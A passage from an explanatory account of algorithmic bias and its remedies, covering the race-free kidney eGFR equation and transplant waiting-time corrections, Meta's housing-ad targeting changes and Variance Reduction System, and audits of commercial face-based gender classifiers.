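Some hospitals dealt with the problem on their own by reporting the non-Black figure for everyone. This removes the race multiplier but keeps the other coefficients, which were fitted alongside it and describe only patients who aren't Black.

In July 2020 two US kidney organisations, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology, set up a task force on the question. After ten months of work it recommended that all US laboratories adopt a new CKD-EPI equation, for which researchers had estimated every coefficient again without race. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives the formula:

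eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

Scr is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre. For men κ is 0.9 and α is −0.302, and for women they are 0.7 and −0.241. In anyone with failing kidneys, creatinine is well above κ, so the "min" term equals 1 and has no effect.

For a man of 54 with a creatinine of 3.6, four times κ, the new equation gives 142 × 4^−1.2 × 0.9938^54, or 19.2. The 2009 equation would have given about 18 if he wasn't Black and 20.9 if he was. The new equation therefore lowers the estimate for a Black patient, who now qualifies, and raises it for a non-Black patient, who still qualifies. But a non-Black man of the same age with an old estimate of 19 would now get about 20.2 and have to wait to qualify.

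### Where the errors went

The task force relied mainly on a study led by the kidney specialist Lesley Inker, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. Inker's team, writing in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2021, compared each version of the equation with measured GFR in people whose data had played no part in the fitting. These were the median errors, in GFR points:

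| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The old equation did overestimate Black patients' kidney function. Deleting the multiplier led to an underestimate nearly twice as large. Refitting halved that error but made the estimates less accurate for everyone else, whose estimates had been almost exactly right. The gap between the two groups' errors is about 7.5 points in both race-free versions, compared with 3.2 in the original. This gap is hard to avoid because an equation without race has to give the same answer to two people with the same creatinine, age and sex. If measured GFR differs on average between the groups at those same values, refitting can only change how the error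 is divided between them.

*CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, describes errors in the same directions and rates the 2009 equation as more accurate for patients who aren't Black. Shrestha and colleagues say the 2021 equation is more accurate, but the table doesn't support this for either group.

The errors near the transplant threshold are probably smaller, since the multiplier adds about 3 points to an estimate of 18 but more than 14 to an estimate of 90. Individual estimates also vary much more than these medians suggest. In Inker's study, at least 85% of estimates from every version fell within 30% of the measured value, or between 14 and 26 for someone whose true GFR is 20. Random errors of that size delay some patients and favour others, whereas the multiplier raised every Black patient's estimate.

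Switching from the 2009 equation to the 2021 equation lowers the estimated number of people in the US with chronic kidney disease from 29.6 million to 26.9 million, according to *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*. But Shrestha and colleagues cite a prediction that more than 400,000 Black adults would be newly diagnosed.

### Changing the rules, then the dates

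The OPTN barred transplant programmes from using any equation with a race variable, without waiting for every laboratory to switch. It later required them to correct waiting times that the old equations had shortened. The dates below come mostly from Poff (2025), *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*.

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| 27 July 2022 | Transplant programmes must use race-free equations for all OPTN purposes |
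| 5 December 2022 | The OPTN board unanimously approves the correction of past waiting times |
| 5 January 2023 | The correction takes effect |
| 3 January 2024 | Deadline for programmes to review their whole waiting list, notify patients and submit corrections |
| 4 January 2024 | Programmes must continue to do the same for newly registered patients |
| 10 September 2025 | Programmes must keep written protocols for confirming race, notifying patients and searching for old records |

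The second rule was necessary because the first applied only to new calculations and did not change the dates from which patients' waiting time was counted. A Black patient who should have qualified in 2018 but did not until 2020 still had the 2020 date after July 2022, and remained behind people who had qualified in 2019. Someone had to find out when the patient would have qualified and correct the date.

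To get a patient's waiting time corrected, a programme must document a past test on which the patient's eGFR was above 20 with the race multiplier but would have been 20 or lower without it. The OPTN then backdates the waiting time to that test. The original proposal, OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, encouraged programmes to take part but did not require it.

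### 274 candidates at one hospital

Obayemi and colleagues examined how this worked at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant centre in Illinois. The hospital had dropped the race multiplier in November 2021 and assigned staff to the corrections throughout 2023. Staff wrote to every patient on the waiting list, then obtained a list of Black candidates from the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which manages the waiting list. They searched the hospital's electronic records by hand for each candidate's oldest qualifying result and sent it to UNOS for verification.

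| Outcome | Candidates |
| --- | --- |
| Received a correction | 109 |
| No qualifying laboratory record found | 104 |
| Already removed from the list | 26 |
| Already transplanted | 26 |
| Died | 9 |
| Total | 274 |

The 109 patients gained 2.7 years on average, with a range from one month to 21 years. The median was 1.7 years, so a few very long corrections raised the average. By July 2024, 27 of the patients had received a kidney.

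Nearly as many patients, 104, got no correction because the hospital could not find the paperwork. Kidney patients have blood tests in emergency departments, family doctors' offices and commercial laboratories, and a transplant centre may have no access to those results. The easiest result to find was the one from the day the patient joined the list, which was the source for 62% of those who received a correction and 41% of those who didn't. Some clinics also reportedly erased old results that used the race-based calculation, which would destroy the evidence a patient needs.

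The study counts all 274 as eligible, but some of the 104 may not have lost any time. People who first learn of their kidney disease when they need emergency dialysis may never have had a test where the multiplier made a difference. Its data don't distinguish them from people whose tests exist elsewhere. The study found no significant difference in age, insurance, education or neighbourhood deprivation between those who gained time and those who did not. At two other hospitals, 26% and 54.3% of candidates received corrections, and the researchers suspect that some of the variation reflects how hard each centre looked for past tests.

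### How many people gained time nationally

By January 2024, all 230 active kidney programmes had told the OPTN that they had finished reviewing their waiting lists. Howell (2024), in *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report*, counted 13,528 patients whose waiting time had been corrected by then. The median gain was 1.7 years of waiting time, the same as at Northwestern.

By June 2025, more than 21,000 Black candidates had received corrections, which credited them with a combined 51,061 years of waiting time, and 7,484 of them had received a kidney. These figures come from a study led by Rohan Khazanchi, a doctor at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, who was surprised that fewer than one in three Black candidates had received a correction. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List* (Glasgow, 2026) reports that Jesse Schold of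 the University of Colorado found a similar share in the first year, 32% of Black candidates' listings, and variation between centres.

Some of the other two-thirds had nothing to correct. But Schold suggests that patients with better access to care probably also had better access to old test results. If so, the correction worked best for people who had already received the most medical attention, much as the hospital cost score favoured patients with higher past bills. The 2025 rule on written protocols is meant to make the searches more consistent by requiring programmes to list the sources they will check and record what they found for each patient.

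The multiplier also delayed referrals to kidney specialists and transplant centres. Some people will have died before anyone registered them, and no search can help those who never reached the list. In February 2026 a federal judge was considering whether to allow a class action against UNOS and the Cedars-Sinai hospital over the lost time, according to Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026).

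### What happened to transplant rates

Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, compared the two years before the equation rule of July 2022 with the two years after. The share of kidney transplants that went to Black patients rose from 28.4% to 30.2%. Among Black recipients, the share transplanted before they needed dialysis rose from 11.5% to 15.0%. The report also gives the chance of receiving a kidney from a deceased donor within a year of joining the list, for people who joined in the year before the rule or the year after:

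| Candidates | Year before | Year after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 23.7% | 26.9% |
| Hispanic | 23.0% | 23.9% |
| White | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Asian | 18.0% | 21.3% |

Asian candidates gained as much as Black candidates although neither rule was meant for them, so the table alone is weak evidence that the rules caused the increase for Black candidates. Deaths on the waiting list fell in every group. The period after July 2022 also includes the backdating of waiting times, so its effect can't be separated from that of the new equation.

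*Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) looked at the corrections more directly, following 166,099 adult candidates over the 14 months before and after January 2023. The rate of transplants from deceased donors rose significantly for Black candidates but not for others with similar characteristics and waiting time. The study found no corresponding difference in deaths.

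Khazanchi's study covers a longer period, January 2022 to June 2025, and checks for a break in the trend when the correction took effect. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports no significant change in the rate for other candidates, but a jump of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings for Black candidates (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). Their rate then declined by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month.

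This decline more likely came from something that affected all candidates than from the correction wearing off, because the rate for other candidates also fell by 0.10 a month. ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* treats the decline as a sign that the gains have stalled, but a single round of backdating would produce a jump rather than a continuing rise.

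Nobody else's rate fell, partly because the supply of kidneys increased. In Li's figures, total kidney transplants grew from 49,296 to 54,621 between the two periods, enough for the number going to white patients to rise while their share fell. With a fixed supply, the corrections would have delayed transplants for some other patients, since a kidney that goes to one patient can't go to another.

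### The case for keeping race in clinical models

Removing race from the kidney equation was easier than removing a sensitive input from a large model, because the remaining inputs (creatinine, age and sex) include little that could act as a proxy for race. The most developed objection to removing race is in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024). Sharad Goel co-wrote both that paper and the research on leaving out features when a label is biased.

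They sort complaints about seven medical algorithms into four kinds: that a model uses race (or fails to), that it recommends a treatment or service to some groups more often, that its error rates differ between groups, and that its label is biased. The hospital cost score is an example of the last kind. They place the kidney equation under the first two, and argue that much of the criticism was really about Black patients qualifying less often. Equal rates are a sensible goal only if the groups have equal need, and an estimate that is too low can harm the patient by leading to a mistaken diagnosis or unnecessary treatment.

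Inker's figures support them on the direction of the error, since both race-free equations underestimate Black patients' kidney function. The figures give less support to the claim that the race-aware equations were largely accurate for both groups. The 2009 equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function by 3.7 points, and the 2021 equation underestimated it by 3.6. Doctors use the same estimate for decisions about transplants and other treatment, so an estimate that is too high delays a transplant and one that is too low risks overtreatment.

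Coots and colleagues measured the errors caused by omitting race from a model that predicts type 2 diabetes. Using survey data on about 18,000 US adults, they trained one model on age and body mass index and another on those two inputs plus race. Guidelines recommend a blood test for anyone whose risk is above 1.5%. The model without race underestimated Asian patients' risk, so using it would miss some who needed the test. It also overestimated white patients' risk, which would lead to unnecessary tests for some of them.

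### How much the lost accuracy matters

But in the same experiment, 94% of people received the same advice from both models, even though the model without race was clearly miscalibrated. Coots and colleagues put a value on each decision, with a fixed cost for every test and a fixed benefit for every case found. Measured against screening nobody, the total benefit was only 0.2% higher with race included. The people whose advice changed were mostly close to the threshold, where the test's benefit about equals its cost, so a wrong recommendation made little difference to them. The researchers weigh this small gain against the possible harms of using race, such as stigma and the false impression that race is a biological cause of disease. They leave the choice open and describe their valuation as a simplified illustration.

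That reassurance does not carry over to the transplant list. The diabetes threshold is set where a typical patient should be indifferent to having the test. Patients with failing kidneys do care whether their waiting time starts at 20.9 or only once they are sicker, and a median correction of 1.7 years is a long time on a list where people usually wait three to five. Moving one patient up the list also moves others down, whereas giving one person a blood test takes nothing from anyone else. Coots and colleagues likewise separate algorithms that ration something scarce from those that don't. They accept that policymakers may want more equal access to kidneys even if a healthier Black patient sometimes goes ahead of a sicker white one, but they want that choice made openly and not through an equation that gets patients' kidney function wrong.

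Removing race can also reduce the treatment a group receives. The American Heart Association's newer cardiovascular risk equations, PREVENT, leave out race and include a measure of deprivation based on the patient's postcode. Coots and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to them would make about 17 million US adults ineligible for statins or blood pressure drugs, including a larger share of Black adults than white adults. The older equations overestimated everyone's risk, so many of those people may not have needed the drugs. The developers report that PREVENT is well calibrated for Black patients, which suggests that a model can sometimes do without race if it has better information about what race was standing in for.

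Kidney medicine has a candidate for that too in cystatin C, another substance that the kidneys clear from the blood, whose level does not appear to depend on race. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* pooled tests of equations that use both cystatin C and creatinine, some fitted with race and some without. The average error was 1.8 points in both Black and other participants, although the figure for Black participants was much less certain. Coots and colleagues also regard the race-free equation with cystatin C as approximately calibrated. But the cystatin C test is relatively expensive and many places don't offer it, so the two kidney organisations recommended the creatinine equation for general use.

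## Facebook advertising: removing demographic inputs, then changing delivery

In 2019 Facebook removed age, gender and other demographic inputs from one of its advertising tools, but the tool's results barely changed. It could still draw on a large record of what people did online, whereas the kidney equation had only three inputs left after race was removed. In 2023 the company, by then called Meta, launched a second redesign that measures who is seeing a housing ad and adjusts the ad's bids to correct any imbalance.

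Two stages determine who sees an ad. In *targeting*, the advertiser chooses which people are eligible to see it. In *delivery*, Facebook's software selects which of those people to show it to. The 2019 redesign changed targeting, and the 2023 redesign changed delivery.

### Dropping age, gender and zip code

Lookalike Audiences, the tool that Facebook changed in 2019, finds people who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. The advertiser uploads a list of people, called the source audience, and chooses a country and the size of the new audience, from 1% to 10% of that country's population. Facebook matches the list to its accounts, works out what those users have in common, and builds an audience of similar people.

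In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Facebook for letting landlords and estate agents exclude protected groups from seeing housing ads. They settled a year later. For housing, job and credit ads, Facebook replaced Lookalike Audiences with a version called Special Ad Audiences, which could not use the profile fields for age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, "interested in" or zip code. It could still use country, region, profession and field of study.

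Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether removing demographic inputs made the audiences less skewed. They used New York's public voter records to make source lists of 10,000 people, ranging from all women to all men. From each list they created a Lookalike audience and a Special Ad audience, then showed both the same ad for Google's search engine. They could show this ad to a Special Ad audience because Facebook didn't check whether an ad declared as a housing, job or credit ad really was one.

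With an all-women source list, 96.1% of the people who saw the ad through the Lookalike audience were women, compared with 91.2% through the Special Ad audience. The paper's results section gives the first figure as over 97%. With an all-men list, the share of men was over 99% through the Lookalike audience and over 95% through the Special Ad audience. Age hardly changed either, as lists of 18- to 24-year-olds produced an average age of 21.9 with both tools.

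Facebook doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see their ads, so the researchers had to estimate it. They made source lists of 10,000 Black or 10,000 white voters from North Carolina, where voter records include race. They then used Facebook's estimates of a campaign's potential reach to calculate how much each audience Facebook built from these lists overlapped with larger lists of 900,000 Black and 900,000 white voters. In the paper's example, a Lookalike audience could reach 397,000 people, or 360,000 once the researchers excluded everyone on the large white list. The difference of 37,000 was about 46% of the 81,000 people the large white list could reach.

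| Source list | Tool | Share of the large Black list included | Share of the large white list included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In these figures, removing the profile fields did not reduce the racial skew. With the Black source list, the gap between the two shares grew from 45 to 50 percentage points, and with the white list it stayed at about 25. The researchers repeated the test with 20 source lists for each race and found a slightly smaller skew with Special Ad Audiences. But most people in the new audiences weren't on the North Carolina lists, so their race is unknown. The researchers therefore call the results on race suggestive rather than conclusive.

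### Why the remaining features were enough

Facebook said that the new tool looked for similarities in online behaviour. If 30% of women and 10% of men follow a certain page, then in a population with equal numbers of each, 75% of the page's followers will be women. If a second page has the same appeal, and following one page doesn't affect a woman's or a man's chance of following the other, then 90% of the people who follow both will be women. Among people who also follow a third such page, the figure is 96%. Following all three pages therefore indicates gender almost as reliably as the profile field that Facebook removed, even though following any one of them does not.

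The source list also acts as a label, because the tool's task is to find people like those on it. If everyone on the list is a woman, any behaviour more common among women helps with that task, so the tool will use it. Sapiezynski's team saw the result as a natural consequence of how such systems work, and did not accuse Facebook of implementing the change badly or breaking the settlement.

Facebook's Special Ad audience tool has no gender field, but an employer that uses it to find recruits may still copy the make-up of its workforce. To test this, the researchers acted as if they were recruiting for Facebook. They generated every possible company email address with two to five letters before the @ sign, over 12 million in total, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. Men made up 88% of the people shown a job ad aimed at the Special Ad audience built from those users, compared with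 54% for an audience built from random US phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the first group and 15% of the second.

That August, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development had proposed a rule that would let companies defend a model against some discrimination claims by showing that its inputs were not close proxies for protected characteristics. A company could check each input separately, as with the three pages above, and find no close proxy.

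### Skew that arises in delivery

Ads aimed at a balanced audience could still be delivered unevenly. When Sapiezynski and colleagues advertised jobs to the audience built from random phone numbers, 72% of the people shown an ad for supermarket work were women, and 66% of those shown an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence were men. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), by Muhammad Ali and colleagues, had already found that real job and housing ads reached audiences skewed by gender and race despite neutral targeting. Ali's team attributed the skew to market effects and to Facebook's predictions about which users would find an ad relevant, so changing the targeting tool could not fix it. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) acknowledges that outside researchers were raising concerns about delivery around the time of the 2019 settlement.

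The US Department of Justice sued Meta over its housing ads in June 2022, and the two sides settled immediately. The *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of that year and to build a system to reduce differences in ad delivery by gender and by estimated race or ethnicity. Meta denied wrongdoing. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time, according to the Justice Department's web page on the case.

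Meta launched the Variance Reduction System (VRS) for US housing ads in January 2023. It later chose to extend the system to US job and credit ads and announced a launch in Canada, according to the company's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023).

### How the Variance Reduction System works

Whenever there is space to show someone an ad, the ads aimed at that person compete in an automated auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for each ad's score:

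total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Advertisers generally set only an overall budget, and Meta decides how much to bid for each person.

Suppose a flat-rental ad has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.05, and Meta's model predicts that 2% of women but only 1% of men will click on it. Its total value is 0.25 for a woman and 0.15 for a man. If the best rival ad has a total value of 0.20 for everyone, the rental ad will go only to women, even though the landlord targeted both.

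The VRS applies a multiplier to the bid. Multiplying the bid for men by 1.6 would raise the ad's value to 16 × 0.01 + 0.05, or 0.21, just enough to win. A multiplier below 1 would lower its value for women.

The system compares two ratios to decide which way to adjust the bids. Both count *impressions*, the times an ad appears to someone. The *eligible ratio* describes the people the advertiser's targeting allows, counting all the ads they saw from any advertiser over the past 30 days. The *delivery ratio* describes the people who have seen this ad.

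eligible ratio of a group = all ad impressions shown to eligible people in the group ÷ all ad impressions shown to everyone eligible

delivery ratio of a group = this ad's impressions shown to the group ÷ all of this ad's impressions

The settlement calls the difference between them "variance", though it isn't the statistical quantity of that name:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

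If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but the ad's delivery ratios are 0.4 for men and 0.6 for women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 0.1. This means a tenth of the ad's impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible ratios. For race, the formula adds up the differences for four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other.

Using past impressions as the baseline gives more weight to people who spend more time on Meta's platforms. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women but the men saw 60% of past ads, an ad that goes 60% to men has a variance of zero. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, written for the advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) argues that a fairness target should not depend on how a platform delivered ads in the past.

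Users report their own gender, but Meta has to estimate race. It uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which starts with the racial makeup of people with the user's surname and then adjusts for where the user lives. If half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in a particular zip code, the method estimates a 75% chance that someone with that surname and zip code is Black. Meta now uses zip code for this estimate, though Facebook had removed it from its targeting tool because it can reveal race.

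### A redesign that includes monitoring

Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) describes the process. Once enough people have seen an ad, the system measures its audience and compares the result with the eligible ratio. If they differ, it adjusts the bids. It repeats these steps throughout the campaign. The system had already learned how to make these adjustments through *reinforcement learning*, or training by trial and error.

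The software receives the latest measurements for each group, with random noise added to protect privacy, and a numerical summary of the person who might see the ad. It doesn't receive anyone's gender or estimated race, so to correct an imbalance, it must be able to tell at least roughly from the summary which group the person belongs to. It therefore probably relies on the same kind of proxies that kept the 2019 redesign from working.

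The VRS combines redesign with monitoring, since its measurements affect the next round of bids. But it corrects the bid and doesn't change the estimated action rate. If the model still predicts that men won't click on the rental ad, the VRS has to keep compensating for it, and the skew would probably return if Meta switched the VRS off.

Meta acknowledges that the system has little chance to correct itself on ads with few impressions, that measurements arrive with a delay, and that reducing variance for gender can conflict with reducing it for race.

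### The targets and the outside reviewer

The settlement sets targets for how many housing ads must stay within a variance of 10% or 5%. These targets became stricter over time. Ads with fewer than 300 impressions are exempt. The table shows the figures for ads with over 1,000 impressions, including the results from the first reporting period in 2023.

| Measure | Early target | Achieved in the first period | Final target |
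| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender variance within 10% | 82.6% of ads | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Gender variance within 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% |
| Race variance within 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Race variance within 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% |

The final targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions are a little lower. For a variance of 10%, they are 90.2% of ads for gender and 80.1% for race.

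As the VRS launched, the U.S. Department of Justice concluded in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* that the system would "substantially reduce the variances" in housing ads. A US attorney said the settlement set a new standard for dealing with discrimination by machine learning.

The consulting firm Guidehouse checked Meta's figures for the first period and confirmed that the company had met its targets. Its calculations matched Meta's exactly, as they did in later reports. Guidehouse used data that Meta had already totaled for each ad, so it could check the arithmetic but not the underlying counts. Imana and colleagues point out that the firm ran no test ads and received no information about costs. Meta proposed the reviewer, subject to the Justice Department's consent, and paid for its work, though the settlement let the reviewer ask for more information and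 provided for a court to settle disputes.

The targets also have two gaps that accurate reporting would not reveal. They count impressions rather than people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman can have a variance of zero. They also give every ad equal weight, however many people see it. The 81.0% target for race lets Meta leave out 19% of ads. In a sample of about 32,900 political ads analyzed by Imana's team, the 19% with the most impressions accounted for 78.9% of the 1.3 billion total. The researchers have no evidence that Meta leaves out the ads with the most impressions, but they recommend that the reviewer check.

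### An independent test

Imana and colleagues ran their own test of the VRS using pairs of identical ads, one with the system and one without. They turned the system on by declaring an ad to be for housing. Real housing ads must carry that declaration and so could not run without the VRS, so the researchers used six ads for other products and services: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours, targeting a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. The researchers tested each ad for gender and for race on three different sets of voters, which made 36 pairs.

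In all 18 pairs that measured variance by race, it was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it, including 15 pairs where it was below 5% with the VRS. Gender needed less correction, because variance was already below 5% without the VRS in 15 of the other 18 pairs. Some of Meta's high scores on its gender targets may therefore reflect ads that were never very skewed.

The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads that used the VRS. Comparing those ads with their own average makes the VRS look good almost by definition. The system did bring the audiences of very different ads close to the same racial mix, which is strong evidence that it was working, but the test can't show whether that was the right mix.

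### Higher costs and levelling down

The ads with the VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average than those without it, and the cost per thousand people reached was 12.02% higher. These figures largely describe the same effect, since reaching fewer people for the same money raises the cost per person. The advertiser pays the added cost and isn't told how the system has changed the bids.

Without the VRS, the hair product ad's audience skewed towards Black people and women, as the researchers had expected. In four of the six pairs, the VRS reduced the ad's reach in both of the groups being compared. This is *levelling down*, which means narrowing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. In a fifth pair, one group lost many viewers without a matching gain in the other. The settlement allows this because its targets apply only to each group's share of impressions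 and set no minimum for the total.

The test has some weaknesses. The two ads in each pair went to different voters to keep the ads from competing with each other, so rival advertisers could have affected one ad more than the other. The campaigns were small and none was for housing, so the 12% figure is a rough guide to what a landlord would pay. The results on levelling down come from a single ad.

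### Splitting the budget between groups

Imana's team also tested whether reaching a fairer audience had to cost more. They compared one $20 campaign using the VRS with four $5 campaigns aimed separately at Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, using the same six ads, the split campaigns reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person. This is probably because each split campaign could be shown to the cheapest viewers within its own group, whereas the VRS has to change the result of an auction that favours somebody else.

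An ordinary landlord couldn't do this, because Meta doesn't let housing advertisers target by race or gender. The researchers could because they had voter records. Meta could split the budgets itself using the race estimates it already makes, although errors in those estimates would put some people in the wrong campaign. Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal impressions, since some groups cost more to reach. The researchers present the method as evidence that better options than the current VRS exist, and don't claim to have found the best one. They also suggest requiring that the VRS not reduce an ad's total impressions, or having Meta pay part of the cost.

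### Job, credit and education ads

The settlement's targets apply only to housing. To see how the VRS worked where Meta had adopted it voluntarily, Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad again, declaring it first as a job ad and then as a credit ad. Its audience was 55% to 60% Black in both cases, compared with 43% to 44% when they declared it as a housing ad and 60% to 65% without the VRS. The system apparently corrected much less where no legal target applied. When the settlement was announced, the civil rights lawyer Peter Romer-Friedman told ProPublica that eliminating algorithmic bias had always been "a question of will". The results for job and credit ads fit that view, although one product tested on three audiences is weak evidence.

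The system did not cover education ads. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, paired ads for for-profit colleges, which have historically aimed their marketing at Black students, with ads for public universities. The ads in each pair ran at the same time and targeted the same audience, half Black and half white. To infer viewers' race, the researchers chose Black voters from one part of North Carolina and white voters from another, then used Meta's reports on viewers' locations. They repeated each test with the areas swapped.

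The first ads used similar wording and had no faces in the pictures. In all six tests, Black people made up a larger share of the for-profit college's audience, by 2 to 7 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in five. The difference grew to between 9 and 13 points when the ads used pictures from the colleges' own advertising, which often showed Black students for the for-profit colleges and white students for the public ones. The researchers also tested three for-profit colleges that had faced legal action over deceptive marketing. In one comparison, 52% of the people who saw the ad for DeVry University were Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State University.

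The researchers ran these ads between April 2023 and April 2024, when the VRS was already operating for housing ads. The VRS could probably have reduced this skew too. Two of the six ads in the later test were for universities, and declaring them as housing ads brought their variance by race below 10%.

### After the court's supervision

The four-year settlement and the court's supervision ended on 27 June 2026 unless the two sides extended them. There appears to be no public record of an extension, and Meta doesn't seem to have said whether the VRS is still running. In December 2023 Austin promised that Meta would post the reviewer's reports on an ongoing basis, but by July 2026 the company had not updated that page again. The latest report listed on the Justice Department's case page is from October 2024 and was revised that December.

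The limits on targeting are still in force. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, bars advertisers from targeting housing, job and financial ads by gender or zip code, and generally by age. Lookalike audiences are also unavailable for these ads. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, shows that the special categories were still on Meta's help page on 10 August. These sources don't show whether Meta still corrects delivery. Outside researchers could find out by repeating the paired campaigns, which need only an ordinary advertising account and $20 per ad.

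## Face analysis: more varied training images and different architectures

Meta could correct its housing ads while they were running because it had an estimate of each user's race. A program that analyses faces usually has only a photograph, so it can't easily apply a different correction to each group. To reduce its bias, developers mostly have to change the model, either by training it on more varied faces or by choosing a different architecture.

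Face analysis includes *gender classification*, which labels a single photograph "male" or "female", and *face recognition*, which compares photographs and estimates whether they show the same person. The audit that drew attention to bias in this field tested gender classification, but people have often cited it as if it had tested face recognition.

### An audit of three gender classifiers

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested products that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ offered to software developers (*Gender Shades*, 2018). None of the three companies gave accuracy figures on a standard test set in its documentation.

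The researchers built their own test set from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose parliaments with many women, in countries where most people's skin is near the darkest or lightest end of the human range. A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers called the first three types "lighter" and the other three "darker". The table gives the share of each group that each product misclassified.

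| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

(The paper's formal definition of these rates is closer to a false discovery rate, but the group figures match the totals only if they are shares of each group.)

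Darker women made up 21.3% of the test set but 61% to 72% of the errors. Looking at sex or skin type alone would have hidden much of this. For example, Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker people, and almost all of those it misclassified were women.

Differences between the countries' photographs can't fully account for the gap in error rates. The photographs from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others, so the researchers looked separately at the 437 South African members, whose photographs were consistent and whose skin types varied widely. In this group, Microsoft's product made no mistakes on the men or the lighter women but misclassified 23.8% of the darker women. Face++ misclassified 36.0% of the darker women, and IBM misclassified 33.1%.

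Skin colour may not be the direct cause either. The researchers suggest it may correlate with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the products' training data. If so, adding darker faces from only one part of the world might not help everyone with darker skin.

### How test sets hid the errors

Buolamwini and Gebru also examined two public test sets. In IJB-A, which the US government released in 2015 and intended to be geographically diverse, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and 4.4% were women with darker skin. In Adience, a test set for classifying gender and age, 86.2% had lighter skin. Earlier researchers had estimated that Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of celebrity photographs that was the standard test for face recognition, was 77.5% male and 83.5% white.

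These were test sets, and none of the three companies had disclosed its training data, so the audit couldn't establish that a shortage of darker faces in training had caused the errors. But it does help explain how a developer could have missed them. If IBM's product had been tested on the same mix of people as IJB-A, and its error rate for each group had stayed the same, its overall error rate would have been 5.1% instead of 12.1%. For Face++, it would have been 3.3% instead of 10.0%.

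### The products after the audit

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the three products on the same photographs, along with products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. All three original companies had released updates within seven months of the first audit. Their products' overall error rates fell by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points. Microsoft's product had started at 6.3%, so even the smallest drop would have left it below 1%.

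Error rates for darker women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 points. The largest fall took one product from more than 34% to about 4%. The two companies that had escaped the first audit did much worse:

| Product | Everyone | Darker women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 8.66% | 31.37% |
| Kairos | 6.60% | 22.50% |

Kairos's figures are close to Microsoft's 2017 figures, and Amazon's are not far from those of Face++. This fits the idea that the publicity pushed the named companies to improve, but doesn't prove it, because Amazon and Kairos had no earlier results to compare with and the companies in the first audit were not chosen at random.

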